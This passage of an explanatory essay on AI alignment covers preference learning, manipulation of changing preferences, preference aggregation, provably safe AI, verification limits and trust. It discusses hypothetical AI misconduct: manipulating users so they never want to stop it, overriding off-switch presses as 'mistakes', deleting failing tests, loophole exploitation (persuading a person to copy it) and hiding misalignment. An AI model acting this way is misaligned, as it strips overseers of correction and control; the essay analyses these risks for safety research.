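- She wants nothing, and her moves are mere habits.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and she always succeeds.

Every possible R fits her behaviour if the machine pairs it with a suitable p. Watching more games won't help, because the machine can already predict them all.

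When explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. Reversing a sign in both p and R turns a player who wants to win into one who wants to lose but is bad at it, so the two programs are about equally long. The last two explanations are probably simpler than the truth, because a true account has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

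People still manage to work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. AI researchers usually assume noisy rationality, the same model of random mistakes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for the off switch. For a choice between a and b, it gives:

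P(a) / P(b) = exp(k × (U(a) − U(b)))

Here k measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. Suppose a woman eats crisps on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the tenth. The ratio is 9, so k × (U(crisps) − U(fruit)) is about 2.2, and her choices reveal only this product. If k is 1, crisps are worth 2.2 more to her than fruit, but if k is −1, she tends to do the opposite of what she wants, and fruit is worth 2.2 more. Assuming that k is positive is sensible, but her choices can't prove it. A machine that assumes it will conclude from these choices that she prefers crisps, even if she wishes each time she eats them that she had eaten the fruit.

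Noisy rationality can therefore account for occasional slips but not for weaknesses that always push choices in the same direction. Researchers have also modelled particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and tried to learn people's biases along with their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources. A losing chess move may then be a reasonable choice for someone who can look only three moves ahead.

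The problem may be less hopeless in practice than the theorem suggests. Language models learn from a huge number of human judgements about what other people wanted and what mistakes they made, so the models probably absorb many of the assumptions people share. But those judgements could be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that they vary between cultures.

Human error also matters to control. Milli and colleagues argue against blind obedience, but Armstrong and Mindermann see a "darker side" to that argument, because the robot that served an irrational person best would take control away from her. A machine that can explain any human action as a mistake can also explain a press of the off switch as one.

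### Which self to serve

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that preferences change, sometimes within minutes. Hunger affects how patient people are. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. They favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. So a machine that asks people what they want may affect the answer by asking.

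Russell wonders whether a machine should serve a person as she was in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average over time. He also worries that it might gradually mould her preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda already do. Forbidding all change would make no sense, since babies have to acquire adult preferences as they grow up.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Russell is one of the co-authors. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function stays the same. In theirs, an action can change the person's preferences, θ, as well as the state of the world, s:

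T(next s, next θ | s, θ, action)

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates conspiracy theories, so the first showing is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten showings in a row are worth:

By Bob's preferences at each step: −100 + 9 × 100 = 800
By his original preferences: 10 × (−100) = −1,000

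A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective much like this one. They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine gains by changing them early |
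| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even in one step |
| The person's at the start | The machine locks them in, even if they were bad |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help the person improve on them |
| The person's at each moment, but the machine may not influence them | The machine can often do nothing |
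| The person's now, ignoring the future | The machine is less capable and may still offer clickbait |
| One "correct" set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Those of every self the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than if the machine did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Surprisingly, an assistant that relies on someone's starting preferences can still influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

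Making a system short-sighted doesn't help much either. Clickbait works immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead will take account of the trust that clickbait loses. But looking further ahead also makes slower kinds of manipulation worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the change to a person is permanent. A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment, and plans far enough ahead, will always change the person if that would make her easier to satisfy on average.

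We can't tell from the numbers which kinds of influence are acceptable. The mathematics would be the same if we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, but many parents would approve of the lessons.

Russell said in 2024 that machines should not satisfy preferences by manipulating them. His definition can explain why, because preferences over complete futures can include preferences about how one changes. If Bob would hate a future in which a machine turned him into a conspiracy theorist, a machine that serves his present preferences has a reason not to do it. This explanation works for people with firm views about how they want to change. But it relies on their starting preferences, so it risks locking in whatever they believe today.

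Kanwal and Tran would regulate how people's preferences change, so that they stay coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. But endorsement alone is a weak safeguard, because Bob endorses his new beliefs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which understands a user's values and emotional vulnerabilities could use that knowledge to persuade very effectively. An assistance game encourages a machine to gather much of the same knowledge.

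### Adding people up

So far the machine has served only one person. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot with one free day. It can mend Ann's roof, dig Ben a pond, or clear a path they both use.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few assumptions leave only one kind of rule for such choices. Each person's preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so must the machine's. Everyone must agree about the probabilities, and if they all prefer one outcome to another, the machine must prefer it too. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the machine must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

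U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

| Option | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum if Ann counts double | Sum if we triple Ben's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 10 | 0 | 10 | **20** | 10 |
| Pond | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **24** |
| Path | 6 | 5 | **11** | 17 | 21 |

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose them. But tripling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, since he would still make the same choices. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody decides how to compare Ann's units with Ben's. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much more out of everything than other people do that maximizing the sum would mean giving it everything. Ann and Ben would also both have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they want things.

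The weights can't even stay fixed if people disagree about probabilities. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell cites a result, obtained with two colleagues, that the weights shift towards people whose predictions come true. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 while Ben thinks it is 0.1. If it rains, Ann will count nine times as much as Ben from then on. Both could accept this beforehand, because each expects to be right, but people who often predict badly could end up with almost no say.

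Some people prefer that others be worse off. If insulting Ann would benefit Ben by 4 units and harm her by 3, the insult would increase the total. In his slides, Russell proposes giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy. Few people would defend Ben's cruelty, but envy is hard to separate from ordinary ambition, since part of what makes a gold medal valuable is that other people don't have one. A machine that ignores these preferences also no longer serves whatever preferences people have, because its designers have decided that some don't count.

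A machine that added up everyone's preferences fairly might still have no buyers. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a household robot that leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think no company able to build an impartial machine would have an incentive to do so. They also warn that one machine planning for everyone would concentrate enormous power and probably end up serving its creators' values.

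### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters. Someone choosing between two careers may care about things she can't measure on one scale, in which case she has no preference for a machine to discover. Expected utility theory also covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

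Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The same users might still think, all things considered, that copyright holders should have a veto. The company would miss this if it only added up the answers to its question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. A good general assistant would admit it isn't sure what its user wants. It would help her make an informed choice between careers without trying to pick the best one, let her values develop without manipulating her, and refuse to harm other people. The people affected would negotiate these standards. If they couldn't, designers might use standards those people would have agreed to.

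Chatbot developers already do something like this. When people rate answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they usually apply a standard rather than report what they would enjoy.

Russell could reply that preferences over complete futures are broad enough to include all of this. Someone who thinks copyright holders should have a veto prefers futures in which they have one, and someone who wants to choose her own career prefers futures in which no machine chooses it for her. Russell also counts social structures as evidence of preferences, so his machine could learn from laws and customs. This reply answers the copyright example well. But the more preferences include, the less any single choice reveals about them. Most people also have no settled preference between most pairs of complete futures.

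Standards have similar problems, since working out what people would agree to requires much the same guesswork as working out what they prefer. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people can agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. For example, drivers with very different religions and politics obey the same traffic lights.

### Where control is at stake

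These difficulties threaten control if they leave people unable to notice a bad result or correct it. If the robot clears the path when it should have mended the roof, Ann can complain, and people can change the weights as they change tax laws. Envy, hard career choices and the problem of comparing people mostly affect how good the outcome is, and people can still correct it. They would threaten control if one machine applied its weights to everyone and nobody could alter them.

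Manipulation is more dangerous because a machine that changes what people want may keep them from ever wanting to stop it, even if their off switch works. Human error creates the opposite danger, that people will press the switch and the machine will ignore them because it decides they didn't mean it.

Standards have an advantage here, because they can require a machine to accept shutdown even when it calculates that the person is making a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest extending Thornley's idea of a machine with no preference about how long it runs. Their assistant would have no preference about which tasks people give it, so it would have no reason to persuade them to assign easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

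Russell's reply that people prefer to stay in charge doesn't remove either danger, because they would keep control only as long as the machine believed they wanted it.

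## What a mathematical proof of benefit can and cannot guarantee

If people keep control only while a machine believes they want control, they need good reason to expect that belief to last. Russell wants that reason to be mathematical. In his 2024 talk, he argued that AI will exceed human abilities and that human control is essential, so "the only option is AI systems that are provably beneficial". Otherwise, he said, people would have to do without computers altogether, as in the novel *Dune*.

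"Provable" can refer to at least three different achievements:

| What someone proves | Example | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about an idealised game | A robot with correct beliefs loses nothing by letting a rational person decide | That real machines and people behave like the players |
| A property of a program | A drug pump's software never sets the flow above a limit | That the hardware follows the program, and that the limit keeps patients safe |
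| A bound on risk in the physical world | The pump harms at most one patient in a million | That the model of the pump, the patient and the hospital is accurate |

Russell has used the phrase "provably beneficial" for theorems about games. AI for Good's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?* reports a 2020 talk in which he applied it to a machine that is uncertain what people want and asks permission before acting. By 2024 he was asking for "formal mathematical guarantees and a lot of apparatus around that". The apparatus matters because a theorem about assistance games doesn't protect anyone until engineers can show that a particular machine plays such a game.

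Proofs about programs have already worked outside the laboratory. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a project in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The software, which included seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood prolonged attacks by testers.

Even these proofs are about a mathematical model of the program, which leaves things out. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a framework that limits what an AI agent can do, with a proof that a model of the framework is safe. The proof doesn't cover the Python code that actually runs, its timing, or the hardware.

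### A correct pump and an overdose

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied a pump that gives a patient a drug while a pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates the oxygen in the patient's blood. mLab's *Physiological Control Systems* describes a supervisor program that reads the oximeter and can signal the pump to stop. Without that signal, the pump keeps delivering the drug at the programmed rate.

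Suppose the drug is a painkiller that slows breathing, and engineers prove that the software never lets the pump deliver more than 2 milligrams in an hour and stops it within a second if the oxygen reading falls below 90 percent. For one unusually sensitive patient, 2 milligrams is too much. His oxygen falls to 86 percent, but the oximeter reads 92, so the software keeps the pump running, consistent with both proofs, and he suffers an overdose.

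*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that pulse oximeters misread oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which leads staff to miss dangerously low oxygen.

The engineers could include the oximeter in the proof. If it never reads more than 4 points too high, a pump that stops at any reading below 94 will always stop when the true level is below 90. This proof is more useful than the original because it covers the patient's actual blood oxygen, but it depends on the 4-point limit holding for every patient. If the oximeter reads 6 points too high for some patients, one of them could be at 89 while it showed 95. The wider margin also has a drawback, because the pump will now stop for patients who are in pain and have a true level of 93.

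### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general scheme. Russell, Bengio and Omohundro are among the co-authors. The scheme has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. For the pump, it would cover the oximeter's errors, the drug's effects and what nurses might do.
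- The specification states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of a patient's oxygen staying below 90 percent for a minute is at most one in a million per day.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check the result.

Each part can be weak or strong. A world model can be a simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a description formally derived from physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. A developer could therefore have a flawless proof and a poor model, as the pump's engineers did.

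Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. Then:

P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the pump's model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over 1,000 hours and 37 percent over 10,000 hours, or roughly 14 months. The pump may be much safer than that, since many errors in the model will do no harm. But the control problem is to keep power forever, and with any fixed hourly limit above zero, the guaranteed probability falls toward zero over time. To prevent this, people would have to keep improving the model, which they can do only while they are still in control.

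The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has run a programme based on this scheme since 2024. ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, which it hoped would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile.

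By May 2026 Ammann was in charge and had moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control. Such a firewall would be useful against AI systems that break into computers, but the proof would apply only to the firewall and leave the AI systems themselves unverified.

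Work on verifying AI agents is also at an early stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that only one approach, monitoring an agent's actions as it works, has a demonstrated record in commercial use. The guarantees from such monitoring cover only the next step or the next few. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in it completing its task safely.

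### Understood parts, red lines and hardware that checks

Russell thinks the AI companies have chosen a technology that nobody can make high-confidence statements about. He compares trying to make it safe to trying to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He would rather build AI from parts that people understand, combined in ways they understand, so that engineers could analyse the whole system as they analyse a nuclear power plant. One candidate is probabilistic programming, in which a program explicitly represents what might be true and how likely it is.

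Russell also proposes "formal oracles", systems that only choose which mathematically valid step to take next in solving a problem. Their conclusions must follow from the information people give them, so he says they couldn't lie or manipulate anyone. If the only alternatives were disaster and shutting AI down, people could use formal oracles and might still get much of AI's economic value.

Many answers may satisfy a request, and a valid proof doesn't determine which one the machine gives. Suppose engineers ask an oracle for a bridge design that can carry 40 tonnes, but forget to mention wind. Thousands of designs may meet the request, including some that would collapse in the first storm. The oracle could return one of those with a valid proof that it carries 40 tonnes, and a machine with aims of its own could pick it deliberately.

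Because the meaning of "safe" varies with context and culture, Russell wants developers to prove instead that a system will not cross a few red lines. These are behaviours that are obviously unacceptable and fairly easy to define. His examples include copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. An off switch and a detector that nobody can remove would provide a backup.

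Some of these lines are much better suited to proof than others. Engineers could turn "doesn't copy itself" into rules about which files a program can read and where it can send them. But whether a paragraph of chemistry helps a terrorist depends on what it means, who reads it and what that person already knows. Even a precise rule can leave a loophole. A machine that persuaded an employee to copy it would not have copied itself, on a narrow reading of the rule.

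Russell would change how computers treat software in order to stop people who ignore the rules. A computer now runs almost anything it receives unless a virus scanner flags it. With proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, the developer sends each program with a proof that it follows a stated rule. The computer checks the proof against the program and won't run it if any step fails. If someone alters the program so that it breaks the rule, no valid proof can accompany it. Russell wants hardware to do the checking. He might also stop software from running on hardware that doesn't check, to give people a reason to switch to the new hardware quickly.

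This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only those lines, however complicated the AI system and its proof are. They add that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, so they want chips with their own proofs, including a guarantee that tampering will be detected and will erase the chip's secret keys.

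Russell wants AI as a field to become more like aviation. In his parable, investors decide soon after the Wright brothers' flight that breeding larger and larger birds is more promising than building machines. Eventually the birds can carry passengers, but in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The aviation regulator refuses to approve the birds until the breeders can show that they are safe, so the breeders lobby to abolish the rules. Russell argues that if companies can't show that their product is safe, that is because of the technology they chose, and the public has no duty to lower its standards.

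The parable is persuasive about who should have to provide the evidence. It is less fair about the alternatives, because aircraft with engines did fly, whereas nobody has built a system from fully understood parts that can do what large language models do. Russell himself says his alternatives are still some distance away. Aviation regulators rely on testing, backup systems and the study of past crashes as well as on theory, and an AI system, unlike an aeroplane, might look for gaps in its own safety certificate.

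### Does the halting problem make proof impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that guaranteed containment is impossible in principle. They rely on Turing's proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, where running T is harmless in itself, and write a new program:

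HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, then harm people

The new program harms people only if T halts. The checker would therefore reveal whether T halts, for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no one can contain it without some chance of error.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that works for every program, not a proof about one program that engineers have designed to be checked. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, it notes, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that prints one sentence and stops.

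Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They think that restricted programs would be useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty, and that a superintelligent machine therefore has to be unrestricted. CSER answers that such a machine could solve those problems without running arbitrary programs. Another answer is that people can sometimes limit a program's effects without predicting what it will do. If a small verified device caps the pump's flow, the cap holds no matter which program chooses the dose, even one that never halts. But nobody knows how to build a similar cap for the effects of advice.

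In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run, with a rule that no program may ever open a safe. By running programs and watching them, the gatekeeper will eventually catch every one that opens it. But Pérez-Acle shows that no finite set of rules, backed by evidence that a machine can check, will clear all the programs that never open it.

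One of his example programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. The conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026.

The gatekeeper doesn't have to solve Goldbach's conjecture, however, because it can refuse the program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can still succeed if there is a checkable list containing every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Some harmless programs will be missing from the list, which makes the gatekeeper less useful but no less safe. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were atypical and came from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper. A capable machine might build such programs, but it would gain nothing if the gatekeeper refused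 every program that came without a proof.

Setting a time limit helps only partly. Any rule can be checked if it applies only to a program's first million steps, but for some programs the check takes about as long as running all million. The program might also do what the rule forbids on the very next step, which the check doesn't cover.

Benefit is harder to prove for machines that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people could verify a single fixed, finite system, though it might take impossibly long. But he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing, and he considers such systems narrow.

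Designers could respond by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety. The pump could replace its dosing program every night and still never exceed its limit, as long as it couldn't alter the device that enforces the limit. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code as a sacrifice of generality, and he is right that the machine would have to forgo some safe changes because it couldn't prove them safe. His theorem doesn't establish whether that would leave the machine too limited to be useful, which is a practical question.

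### Harm, the world and opaque networks

A more serious difficulty is the specification gap, the difference between what people mean by harm and what they manage to write down. University of Pennsylvania researchers (2012) listed 97 safety requirements for a generic drug pump. They could express and verify 20 of them in their model. They could put another 23 into formal terms but could not verify them there. A drug pump is a simple machine with one job, and a general assistant would need a far longer list.

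Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they can't yet specify what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can measure something simpler that usually goes along with harm, such as complaints, but a system that optimizes strongly for fewer complaints may reduce them in ways that leave people worse off. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A more capable machine therefore needs a more accurate specification.

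One suggested way round this is to use assistance games. The specification would require the machine to be provably beneficial to the person in the game, whatever her preferences are. But this moves the difficulty from the specification to the world model, which would have to describe how her behaviour relates to her preferences, and behaviour alone can't reveal that.

Andrew Dickson criticizes world models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules, and that even with the rules, no one could collect accurate enough data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. These objections are strong against a proof that a DNA-making machine will never produce anything harmful, but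 much weaker against a proof that it will refuse to make any pathogen on a particular list of known ones, because comparing sequences with a list requires very little knowledge of biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is doubtful, because an AI system needs to know only enough to make one harmful plan work, while a guarantee of safety requires a model that covers every way the harm could happen.

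People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This is manageable for the pump, because its flow limit can hold whichever buttons a nurse presses. It may be far too strict for a machine that gives advice, because someone could misuse almost any advice.

The remaining objection is that neural networks are too opaque to verify. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. Max Tegmark, a physicist and another of the co-authors, describes one solution in *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzed a network that had been trained to add numbers, and produced Python code to do the same. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those not in the network's training data.

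Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it may not extend to everything networks do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety among its priorities, compares such a system to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. Turning networks into verified code therefore means giving up some of their abilities.

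Opacity matters less if a simpler part can limit the damage. An opaque network could choose the pump's dose while a small verified program enforced the maximum. Engineers could then prove that the maximum held without understanding the network, but they still couldn't prove that the network chose good doses within that limit.

### When proofs become cheap

By late 2026, AI systems had solved many famous mathematical problems, and computers had checked some of the proofs line by line. A supporter of formal methods had earlier replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The supporter agreed with most of his specific points but thought AI would become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade.

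That removes one of the main reasons engineers have verified so little software. Few of them could use the tools, and the work was extremely slow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verification practical for many parts of the computer systems that run AI, though verification can't eliminate every risk. A proof checker is also harder to fool than a set of tests, because an agent can delete a test that its program fails, but a theorem about all possible inputs has no separate cases to delete.

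The agent could, however, prove a weaker theorem. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states long before its proof in November 2026, so they knew which statement they wanted proved. Nobody has an equally settled statement of what it would mean for a machine to benefit people. Ammann writes that when proofs become plentiful, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

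AI systems can help write specifications, but they aren't yet reliable at it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that when researchers translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. One requirement for the pump is that it give no extra dose while an alarm is sounding. A translator could write that no extra dose may start during an alarm, or that none may continue. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either version, but under the first, a ten-minute dose that began a second before the alarm would run to the end.

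*Containment Verification* found an even simpler failure, in which the specification passed every check but nothing monitored safety while the system ran, so the proof was valid but provided no protection.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. For example, it could show a nurse the dose that began just before the alarm and ask what the pump should do. This would help, because people are often better at judging a case than at writing a rule. But the nurse would see only the cases the AI chose. If the AI had aims of its own, it could leave out the cases that mattered, so people would need another way to look for them.

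Control may be easier to specify than benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI chips with a remote off switch among the things engineers could try to prove correct fairly soon. "The chip stops computing within one second of receiving this signal" is a precise statement that requires no theory of human preferences. A proof of it would not cover copies of the AI system running on other chips, or ensure that anyone sent the signal in time.

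## Trust as justified belief

A working off switch doesn't help people who can't tell when to press it. When nobody can fully check a machine's work, people have to decide whether to believe that the machine is serving them. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) start from a basic definition used in sociology, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) consider trust justified if the person's evidence makes it reasonable.

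This definition suits Russell's machines, which the University of Oxford's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes as acting in people's best interests. In Yicai's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, Russell hopes that people can remain in control of AI systems and trust them to act safely. Neither statement is a definition of trust. The Open University's *Can We Trust AI?* offers Russell's beneficial machines as an answer, but that only describes a machine that would deserve trust, and people would still need a way to tell whether they had one.

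### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine, so people can trust an untrustworthy machine or distrust a trustworthy one. Jacovi and colleagues call a machine trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning something it is supposed to do, if it can fulfil that contract. They want the contract to be explicit because evidence that a machine can fulfil one contract may be weak evidence that it can fulfil another. For example, an AI agent could shut down on command thousands of times and still give bad medical advice.

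*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines appropriate trust as believing a system to be exactly as trustworthy as it is. Trusting a system too little also has drawbacks. Manzini and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly refuses an AI assistant may miss out on personalised education or good advice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else. An alarm clock that fails to ring can disappoint us but not betray us, because only someone we trust can do that. Annette Baier thought trust also required relying on the other person's goodwill. Russell Hardin thought it required expecting that the other person wants to maintain the relationship and so takes our interests into account. Katherine Hawley thought it was enough that people have a commitment and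 will keep it, whatever their motive.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) objects that AI systems have no goodwill towards us or motivation to act in our interests. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a similar argument by Ryan, who concludes that we can rely on AI but not trust it. Manzini and colleagues reply that people can trust an AI system indirectly, by trusting those who designed and tested it. They add that "reliance" is not ideal either, because it suggests regular, predictable behaviour, which AI systems often lack.

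Whether or not a machine can have goodwill, the reason for its good behaviour matters to the control problem because it helps us predict what the machine will do when circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They can rely on him for now, but they would stop trusting him if they knew his motive. Baier's proposed test for such cases is whether the trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. Trust in a machine that behaved well only because people could still switch it off would fail this test, even if the machine had a perfect record.

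Manzini and colleagues say that to trust a machine, people have to believe both that it is competent and that it is aligned with their values and interests. People have to believe the same of its developers, who need the skill and the motivation to build such a machine. The paper's example is an assistant that seems like a friend who books holidays to suit the user, but that its developers have designed to favour companies that pay them. A hundred pleasant holidays would be good evidence that the assistant can book flights, but little evidence of whose interests it serves unless the user compared prices. Competence is usually easier to see than alignment, and a more competent machine may be better at hiding its misalignment.

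### Good reasons and good luck

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI system to check prescriptions. Its pharmacists review 2,000 of the system's past decisions, question the developer and hire outside testers. Nobody finds a fault, so the hospital starts using the system. A month later a new drug is released, and the system approves a dangerous combination that includes it. The hospital was justified in trusting the system, even though its belief that the system would catch dangerous prescriptions was false.

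A second hospital buys a rival system because the screens look professional, and the system turns out to be excellent. This hospital's belief was true, but only by luck. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, the first hospital's trust was justified, while the second's was well-grounded, meaning that it was placed in something trustworthy.

Jacovi and colleagues discuss a case like the second hospital's. A company with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so products often have both. But if users trust the model because of its interface, they would trust it just as much if someone made its predictions worse. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, even if nothing ever goes wrong. They cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who describe an interface that could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

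Their definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make it better or worse, and then measure their trust again. The more closely trust follows the change, the more of it is warranted. The second hospital would do badly on this test. The first would notice most faults but not the one involving the new drug, so its trust was warranted only for the faults it would notice. It therefore seems more useful to ask which faults the evidence would have revealed than whether trust is warranted in general. People who depend on a benevolent adviser that nobody can check are in the worst position, because they would trust a subtly harmful replacement just as much.

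Manzini and colleagues say that the machine's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but that people have to act on the evidence they have. Acting on evidence is good enough for the first hospital, because it can find the error, switch the system off and apologise. If it could never switch the system off, having had good reasons to trust it would be little consolation.

### Why trust matters more as control weakens

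*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) quotes a definition of trust in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it. People who can monitor and overrule a machine don't need to believe much about it beforehand. A simple calculation shows how quickly the need for such belief grows as they lose that ability.

Suppose a machine is trustworthy with probability p. Using it gains B if it is trustworthy and loses L if it isn't. It is worth using if:

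p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (B + L)

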